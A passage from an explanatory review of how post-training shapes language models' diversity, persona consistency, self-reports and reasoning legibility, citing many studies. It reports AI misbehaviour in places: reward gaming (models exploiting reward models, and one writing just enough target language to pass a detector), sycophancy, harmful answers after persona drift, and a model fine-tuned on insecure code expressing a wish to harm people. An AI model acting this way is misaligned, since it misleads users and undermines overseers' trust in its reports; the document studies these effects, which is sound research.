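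$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z).$$

R is the probability of each choice of subject matter, and Q is the probability of a particular text given that choice. Ordinary SFT changes both, although developers mainly want to change Q. If most of the fine-tuning stories are fantasies, the model learns to write well and also to write fantasies.

The labels described in the previous section separate the two, so SFT mainly changes Q. Models trained this way lost as little as a sixth as much diversity as ordinary fine-tuned models, and they did better on all four sets of prompts tested. But the labels have to be in the pretraining data, so developers can't add the method to an existing model.

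Springer and colleagues found that larger models lose more variety in post-training. They suggest this happens because a larger model can match the fine-tuning data more closely, including its narrow range of subjects. Asking for ideas first, or for several answers in one reply, recovered part of the loss but never all of it. The greater loss in larger models may also explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, they gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from verbalized sampling as smaller ones, since they had more to recover.

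The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that work on the preference data or the reward. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when it selects training pairs, another method gives unusual answers more weight in training, and a third adds a reward for novelty and surprise. All of them directly counteract a preference for typical answers, whether it comes from raters or from the training method.

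### Do different models give the same answers?

If raters everywhere like familiar text, and developers pretrain on much the same web pages, different models should produce similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 requests that real users had sent to chatbots and that had many possible good answers, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, and each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.

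For 79% of requests, a single model's answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a line of phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

The larger models also tended to repeat themselves more. Average similarity was above 0.8 for 20% of requests to the smallest Qwen2 model and 70% of requests to the largest, in line with Springer and colleagues' results. The smallest model probably also wrote less coherently, which would lower its similarity.

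This experiment can't show that post-training makes models alike, because it included only instruction-tuned, chat and reasoning models. Jiang and colleagues name base models as future work. The similarity could come from shared pretraining text, from models trained on one another's output, or from similar post-training. Sun and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma became hard to tell apart after SFT on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Post-training data can therefore make models more alike, but their experiment doesn't show how much it contributes here.

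The similarity scores also need a better comparison than answers to unrelated requests, which score only about 0.11 and make 0.8 look extreme. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

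Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors about time as forming two visible groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, and many other comparisons were rarer. So the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than Jiang and colleagues' description suggests. But when Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics on newer models, time was among the topics with the least varied answers.

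Nobody knows whether people would do better. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so a good predictor of human text should often do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The prompt mattered here too. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the classifiable answers, down from 48%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and more answers could not be classified.

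### The same ideas in different forms

Qiu and colleagues reached a different conclusion by measuring form as well as meaning. They put 279 requests from the same collection to 18 post-trained models, most of them small and openly available, and compared the answers on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{within}}},$$

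where D is the average distance between two answers: from the same model to the same request (within), from different models to the same request (between), or drawn at random from all requests and models. N is 1 if different models are as close to each other as a model is to itself, and 0 if they are no closer than random pairs.

| Measure | Within | Between | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
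| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

N exaggerates the contrast. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, so any two answers to the same request look close in meaning by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found this problem in the earlier study. Whether an answer uses a stock opening depends much less on the request. But a direct comparison of distances within and between models still shows the contrast. Answers from different models are 1.7 times as far apart in meaning as two answers from one model, and 4.8 times as far apart in their use of stock openings. For word sequences the ratio is only 1.1, because even a single model seldom repeats its exact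 wording.

Models can therefore share ideas and still differ in style. Suppose two models both compare time to a river in 90% of their answers, but one always begins with a stock phrase and the other never does. If we pick one answer from each at random, both will mention the river 81% of the time, but the first few words will always show which model wrote which answer. Embeddings mostly capture the shared idea. In Qiu and colleagues' study, embedding similarity had no significant correlation with people's ratings of how alike two answers were in form (0.14). A source classifier like Sun and colleagues' can also use the opening, layout and wording, so it can be right 97% of the time even if the models share most of their ideas.

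The two kinds of similarity have also moved in different directions. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Different models' answers became 10% closer when measured by embeddings, but 10% further apart when compared sentence by sentence. The models became more alike in their use of lists, but the distance between them in their use of formulaic closings grew by 169%. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. The models differed in size and design from year to year, so these trends can't be attributed to post-training alone.

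Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of post-training. The distance in meaning between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the models increasingly differed in their use of headings and of stock openings and closings. The fall in distance is the most direct evidence that preference training makes different models' ideas converge. However, it comes from a single pair of models, both made by the Allen Institute for AI, possibly with similar preference data. The effect of SFT on convergence remains unclear because the base versions needed three example answers in the prompt, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from later stages.

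## Personality questionnaires: does post-training make a model more consistent?

Giving the same answer every time is less of a fault when someone asks an assistant to describe itself than when they ask it for a new story. Researchers have given models the questionnaires psychologists use to measure people's character, both before and after post-training.

Most of these studies use the Big Five, which describes personality with five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings). A questionnaire contains short statements called items, such as "I am the life of the party". The respondent rates each one, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

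### What reliability means

A reliable test gives consistent measurements. Answers to items about the same trait should agree, and repeating the test should give the same answers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separately measures how much a model's choices vary when the same prompt is run again and how much results vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change.

The usual measure of agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha. For k items it is

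$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_T^2}\right),$$

where s_i² is the variance of the answers to item i and s_T² is the variance of the total score. Suppose a model rates three items on extraversion under four different prompts:

| Prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

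The item variances are 2.5, 1 and 2.5, and the variance of the totals is 16.5, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 6/16.5), or 0.95. If the answers to item 3 were 4, 2, 1 and 5 instead, the totals would vary much less and alpha would be 0.12. Alpha is negative when items on the same trait tend to move in opposite directions.

A model's answers can agree across repeated runs simply because of its sampling settings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that a model at temperature 0 repeats its answers almost perfectly, whatever they are.

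### Base models fail the test

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave a model each questionnaire item separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible ratings. Earlier answers therefore couldn't influence later ones, and a base model didn't have to write a usable reply. Each prompt included one of 50 short biographies, such as one of someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. Combining these with five wordings of the instruction and five of the rating scale produced 1,250 versions of every item. The main questionnaire had 300 items.

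Cronbach's alpha for Google's base model PaLM 62B ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, depending on the trait. For its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM 62B, the reliability measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Reliability rose with size among tuned models of the same family, but not among base models.

The researchers also gave the models a shorter Big Five questionnaire with 44 items. Someone who scores high on extraversion in one questionnaire should also score high on it in the other. The table shows the average correlation between scores on the two questionnaires.

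| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The contrast is very large, but a high alpha here means that a model's answers to all the extraversion items move together when the biography changes, not that each tuned model kept one character. Alpha can be calculated only if answers vary, and much of the intended variation came from the biographies. If a model ignored them and gave identical answers every time, its alpha would be undefined.

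The base models may also have failed because they can't use a rating scale. Personality questionnaires reverse the scores of some items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against extraversion. If some prompts lead a model to pick high numbers whatever the statement, and others lead it to pick low ones, its scores on normal and reversed items will move in opposite directions, and alpha can fall below 0. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the skills behind following instructions and understanding language explain much of the improvement.

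### Steadier self-descriptions

Asking the same questions repeatedly without changing the character tests stability more directly. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) did this with six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The models answered the 44-item questionnaire and another on self-regulation, meaning self-control and working towards goals. Three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats gave 27 answers per item.

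The tuned models' scores varied significantly less on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation, but not on the sixth trait, agreeableness (p = 0.54). The size of the drop is unclear because the paper reports it as 40% to 45% in one place and 60% to 66% in another.

The tuned models also described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Han and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that predicted whether a model was tuned from its six scores. An openness score one standard deviation higher, with the other scores unchanged, multiplied the odds that a model was tuned by 4.4 (a coefficient of 1.48). The factor was 2.1 for agreeableness and 0.3 for neuroticism. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no significant difference. Han and colleagues interpret the coefficients as the sizes of the shifts, so that openness rises by about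 1.5 standard deviations, but logistic coefficients don't measure how far a score shifts.

Finally, trait scores were related to self-regulation in a more human-like way in the tuned models. In people, conscientiousness goes with more self-regulation and neuroticism with less. All five traits predicted self-regulation in the tuned models, mostly in the same directions as in people, while only conscientiousness and agreeableness did so in the base models. This could reflect something like a personality, or just a tendency to choose flattering answers. Being organised, kind, calm and self-controlled all sound good, so if some models or prompts favour flattering answers more than others, these scores will rise and fall together.

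We would also expect lower variability if post-training simply concentrates probability on fewer answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, a model's ratings have a variance of 2 if it gives each rating equal probability, but only 0.09 if it gives 4 a probability of 90% and 5 the remaining 10%. This narrowing would make questionnaire scores more stable, just as it makes a model answer 7 whenever someone asks for a random number.

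### Self-reports and behaviour

If the scores described a real disposition, they should predict what a model does. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- For social bias, it matched the names of social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
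- For honesty, it stated its confidence in factual answers twice. One score compared this confidence with its accuracy, and another compared the two statements.
- For sycophancy, it answered moral dilemmas with no agreed solution and then saw a user take the other side.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were significant. Of these, 52% matched the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. Prompts that described the model as agreeable strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had little consistent effect on its sycophancy.

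Han and colleagues show that post-training makes a model's description of itself steadier. They didn't give the base models the behavioural tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether post-training also made behaviour steadier.

There is a little evidence from open-ended writing. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) assigned models a persona and scored how well small units of their text fitted it, how consistent each text was, and how consistent repeated texts were with each other. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

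| Score | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, Instruct | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to persona (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Consistency within a text (0 to 1) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Consistency across repeats (−1 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Post-training improved every score, though by much less than it improved questionnaire reliability. The base models also produced fewer valid texts, so part of the gap again reflects how well a model follows instructions. A model's ability to keep to an assigned character is also different from having a stable character of its own.

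### Better questions help only partly

The Big Five may be a poor tool for this purpose, because even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with specific behaviours above about 0.20. For the follow-up *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, largely the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 11 models about the exact behaviour, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

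When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. For the best Big Five traits, the correlation was only 0.06 to 0.07. But a model in this setup can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. With the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy largely disappeared. Sycophantic behaviour was not consistent from one conversation to the next, so no questionnaire could have predicted it.

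The link remained for honesty and social bias, but for social bias it was in the wrong direction, as models that reported a stronger intention to sort words without bias gave more stereotyped answers (a correlation of −0.59 in the same conversation).

Another possibility is that human traits are the wrong ones to ask about. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors with alphas of at least 0.93. For comparison, 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary answers.

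The average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was 0.09. People and AI judges agreed much better with each other (0.51), so the ratings were not just noise. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly in 25 models, even in scenarios derived from the questionnaire's statements.

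High reliability is therefore weak evidence of a consistent character. Contreras suggests that post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behaviour match that description.

### One character out of many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose a more general explanation of how post-training changes a model's character. They argue that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A base model has no settled voice because the prompt determines which author or character it imitates. In the sum over possible authors from the section on base models, post-training would shift most of the weight to a single author whenever the text is a chat.

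Their best evidence is that training can change a model's behavior in unrelated situations. When researchers fine-tuned a model to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This difference makes sense if training shifts the model toward the sort of character who would give such an answer. Someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request may just be obliging. If training only taught a habit of writing certain code, the wording of the request shouldn't matter so much.

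Assistants also describe themselves in ways that only suit people. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers strengthen internal features that respond to sarcastic or secretive people in pretraining text, the Assistant can become sarcastic or secretive.

Some observations fit this account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if their account can explain both a steady character and a self-contradictory one, it doesn't predict how consistent an assistant will be.

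Post-training also affects the text a model writes outside the Assistant's turns. In one test, the model completed a message in which the user would assign a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, its base model typically gave both outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. The Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

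They are unsure how complete their account is. Post-training on a much larger scale could teach goals that don't belong to any character. They didn't find the account any less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive judgment.

### Leaving the Assistant character

If the Assistant is one character among many, a conversation might move a model towards another character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this shift in the internal activity of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged its activity while it answered in each role. Subtracting the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal answers gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how closely it resembles its usual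 Assistant character.

Much of this structure existed before post-training. In Gemma, the main directions of variation between roles were almost the same in the base model as in the post-trained one. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and mentioned spiritual purposes less. This supports the idea that post-training builds the Assistant out of existing characters.

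Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The three models stayed close to the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Earlier work had found such persona drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

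"Drift" suggests that a model slips a little further with every turn, but the data point to something else. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. It explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, such as a painful confession or a demand to describe what being an AI feels like. In this respect, a post-trained model still follows its prompt rather as a base model does. (Worse performance on tasks spread over several messages, described in the section on InstructGPT, is a separate problem.)

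Models far from the Assistant end gave harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Not every other character was dangerous, though. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues also tried keeping activity along the axis above a minimum level. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its usual character. They didn't run these conversations with base models, so the results don't show how much steadier post-training had made the models.

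### Is the character getting less coherent?

In 2025, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that the Assistant is a badly defined character, that post-training examples show it behaving in many unrelated ways, and that the network has to fill the gaps with patterns from its training data. In 2026, nostalgebraist added, from personal observation rather than measurement, that newer assistants seem to have less coherent characters than older ones.

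In the discussion of the 2025 essay *the void*, one commenter argued that many different characters, including deceptive ones, could behave well throughout training, so training alone doesn't determine which one a model ends up with. Another thought that assistants do acquire a fairly coherent character, because changing one kind of behaviour, as with the insecure code, can change many others.

Testing the 2026 observation would require taking the same measurements on successive releases. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* compares OpenAI models going back to GPT-4, but it measures how stable their choices are on a benchmark, which is different from how coherent their character is.

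### Errors that change between attempts

Reasoning models raise another question about consistency: when they fail, do they fail the same way each time? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. They call the share of variance error-incoherence:

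$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

For code, they scored each software test as 1 if the model's program passed and 0 if it failed, and measured the squared distance from 1. These are the results for a single test:

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
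| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The measure describes only how consistent a model's errors are, so a high incoherence score doesn't mean that the model is unreliable overall or that its text rambles. For example, a program that nearly always passes has very "incoherent" errors, while one that always fails has perfectly "coherent" ones.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance (its error-incoherence). Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, but similar accuracy.

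Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget usually reduced error-incoherence slightly. Averaging several answers reduced it more, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of answers.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the original version called the measure simply "incoherence", which readers would take in its everyday sense. RobertM also argued that the results on model size were too mixed to support the conclusions. Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed that the word had confused people and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

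*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on length. A long chain of reasoning can probably make more of the wrong options look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, even if longer reasoning didn't make the model itself less stable.

All the language models in the main comparisons had already gone through post-training. The experiments therefore show how errors vary among these models, but not whether post-training made the errors more or less consistent.

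## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reinforcement learning that scores the result

When a program checks only the final answer, the reward does not depend on how the reasoning reads. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this almost directly with R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1-Zero became very good at mathematics but its reasoning was hard to read. It also describes how DeepSeek fixed the prose in a second model, R1.

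### Training without examples

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. It skipped SFT because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant thinks first and then answers, with each part inside its own tags. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, weighted equally, for using the tags properly. DeepSeek used no reward model for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit one in long training runs.

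The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times, in this case 16, and compares the attempts with each other. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose all 16 attempts use the tags properly and four are correct. Each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of an attempt, including its wording, more probable if the score is positive and less probable if it is negative.

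DeepSeek used a very weak KL penalty. Its weight was 0.001, so a divergence of 250, which had garbled OpenAI's summaries, would lower the reward by at most 0.25, while a correct answer earned 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero's prose close to the base model's.

### Longer reasoning and "wait"

R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew steadily longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, though longer responses will contain more of most words.

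The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Partway through its algebra, one intermediate version output "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed without being taught. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples during post-training, but the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit may explain part of the late rise in "wait".

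### Why the languages mixed

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within the same reasoning, and afterward it gave only the final answer. It had no SFT stage to give it a uniform style. Neither did Olmo 3's RL-Zero versions, which kept most of the base model's diversity.

DeepSeek suggests that the languages mixed because V3-Base learned mostly from English and Chinese text. That explains which languages appeared, and mixing could then spread through GRPO. Suppose three of the four correct attempts in the example switch language, but only three of the twelve wrong ones do. The attempts that switch have a total score of about 3.5, and those that don't have a total of about −3.5, so GRPO makes switching more likely. This happens whether switching helped the model solve the problem or just coincided with success. Over many questions, the coincidences should mostly cancel out,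 but the reward has no term to correct any that remain.

Other reasoning models mix languages too. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined QwQ-32B-preview, a model from Alibaba, on 500 mathematics problems. The model mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, with about seven switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its answers to English prompts. Some switches were only for a stock phrase, such as an English "wait, let me double check this" in a Chinese answer. In others, the model changed language entirely after running into difficulty.

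Language mixing can serve a purpose. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that models often switch languages to translate part of the question into a language with more training data, or to quote the question in its original language. Accurate switching was correlated with better results, and switching in bursts with worse ones, but harder questions could be causing both the bursts and the errors.

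### Readable examples and a language reward

For R1, DeepSeek first built a small SFT dataset from R1-Zero's solutions. It sampled several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept the correct, reasonably readable ones. People rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had its V3 model translate any reasoning that mixed languages into the language of the question.

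R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The rewriting made R1 use "I" more often, which DeepSeek thought users would find more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the vivid reasoning mostly reflects its own design choices.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language:

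$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

If the reasoning on an English question is 80% English, it earns 0.8, and a correct answer adds 1. The total of 1.8 is more than the 1 earned by a wrong answer with all its reasoning in English, but less than the 2 earned when the answer is also correct.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a much smaller model with 7 billion weights, which had already learned from the readable examples. The reward kept the model's language consistent during training, while the language became steadily less consistent without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with or without the reward, but coding scores were slightly lower with it. The paper shows the size of the coding drop only in a graph and reports no such comparison for R1 itself.

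The next table shows the full-size models' results at each training stage. AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to judge answers to general requests, and CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After first reinforcement learning | After second SFT | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
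| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

R1 is far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and answering general requests, but it never matched R1-Zero's scores on CNMO or GPQA. Making the reasoning readable can't explain the whole difference, because the two models' training differed in many other ways. DeepSeek attributes the early drop in mathematics scores to the small number of examples, but acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have had potential that a human style of reasoning leaves out.

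The model's output was still "sometimes chaotic" when DeepSeek built the second SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, so DeepSeek removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the last stage, a reward model scored the helpfulness of R1's responses based only on their final answers, so training gave the reasoning and the answer different incentives.

Models can also exploit a language reward. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes an earlier method, M-Thinker, in which a language detector passes or fails each response. When training also included a reward from a stronger model that judged the reasoning, the trained model wrote just enough of the target language to pass and the rest in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's reward should be harder to exploit this way, because every word in the wrong language lowers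 it.

### Scoring legibility

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared several reasoning models, including R1-Zero, R1, QwQ and Claude. GPT-4o scored their reasoning, with higher scores for less legible text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and smaller models trained on R1's outputs about 3.3. Claude's reasoning stayed readable. The other models' final answers were readable even when their reasoning was not.

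Jose also tested whether the illegible parts were useful. Accuracy fell when models had to answer from the legible parts alone, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when Jose sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with accuracy overall.

The R1 result turned out to be unreliable. Jose had used a copy of R1 hosted by the company Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a copy hosted by another company, Novita, using the same 100 GPQA questions, without their answer options, and three attempts at each.

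| Host | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partially correct. On the questions where Targon's copy had been least legible, that copy was wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's. The gibberish therefore probably came from a badly configured server, which can garble final answers as well as reasoning. Jose agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper no longer had good evidence for some of its claims, but added that illegible reasoning could still help a model, even if legible reasoning would help more.

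The repeat did not cover R1-Zero, so DeepSeek's own description is better evidence about that model than the score of 4.59.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, discusses the limitations of AI judges and reports further trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that studies define legibility differently, and that reasoning can read smoothly while skipping steps a weaker reader would need.

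Readable reasoning can still have little to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer and whether it leads an outside checker to the same answer. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure either. Training on a small set of good examples before reinforcement learning improved both, much as DeepSeek's examples improved readability.

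### "Disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions"

The strangest published examples come from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The forum post *the unintelligibility is ours* includes the fragment "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". According to one commenter on the post, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text. GPT-5's reasoning used "marinade" in places where it made no obvious sense.

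One possible explanation is that models develop a useful shorthand, since developers often penalise long reasoning to save money. DeepSeek did so when training a later model, V3.2. On logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, V3.2 gradually drops verbs and spaces and shortens the animals' names. But the abbreviations save hardly anything, because cost depends on the number of tokens, and "Dg" is two tokens while "Dog" is one. Writing out all the abbreviated words in one 92-token passage reduced it to 89 tokens.

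The author concludes that V3.2 is imitating the way people write quick notes, a habit it would have picked up in pretraining. A typing error in one model's reasoning supports this. The Chinese for "also don't know" ended in 到 instead of 道. Both are pronounced *dào*, so a person typing by sound can easily choose the wrong one. Models don't type by sound, so this one probably learned the mistake from human text.

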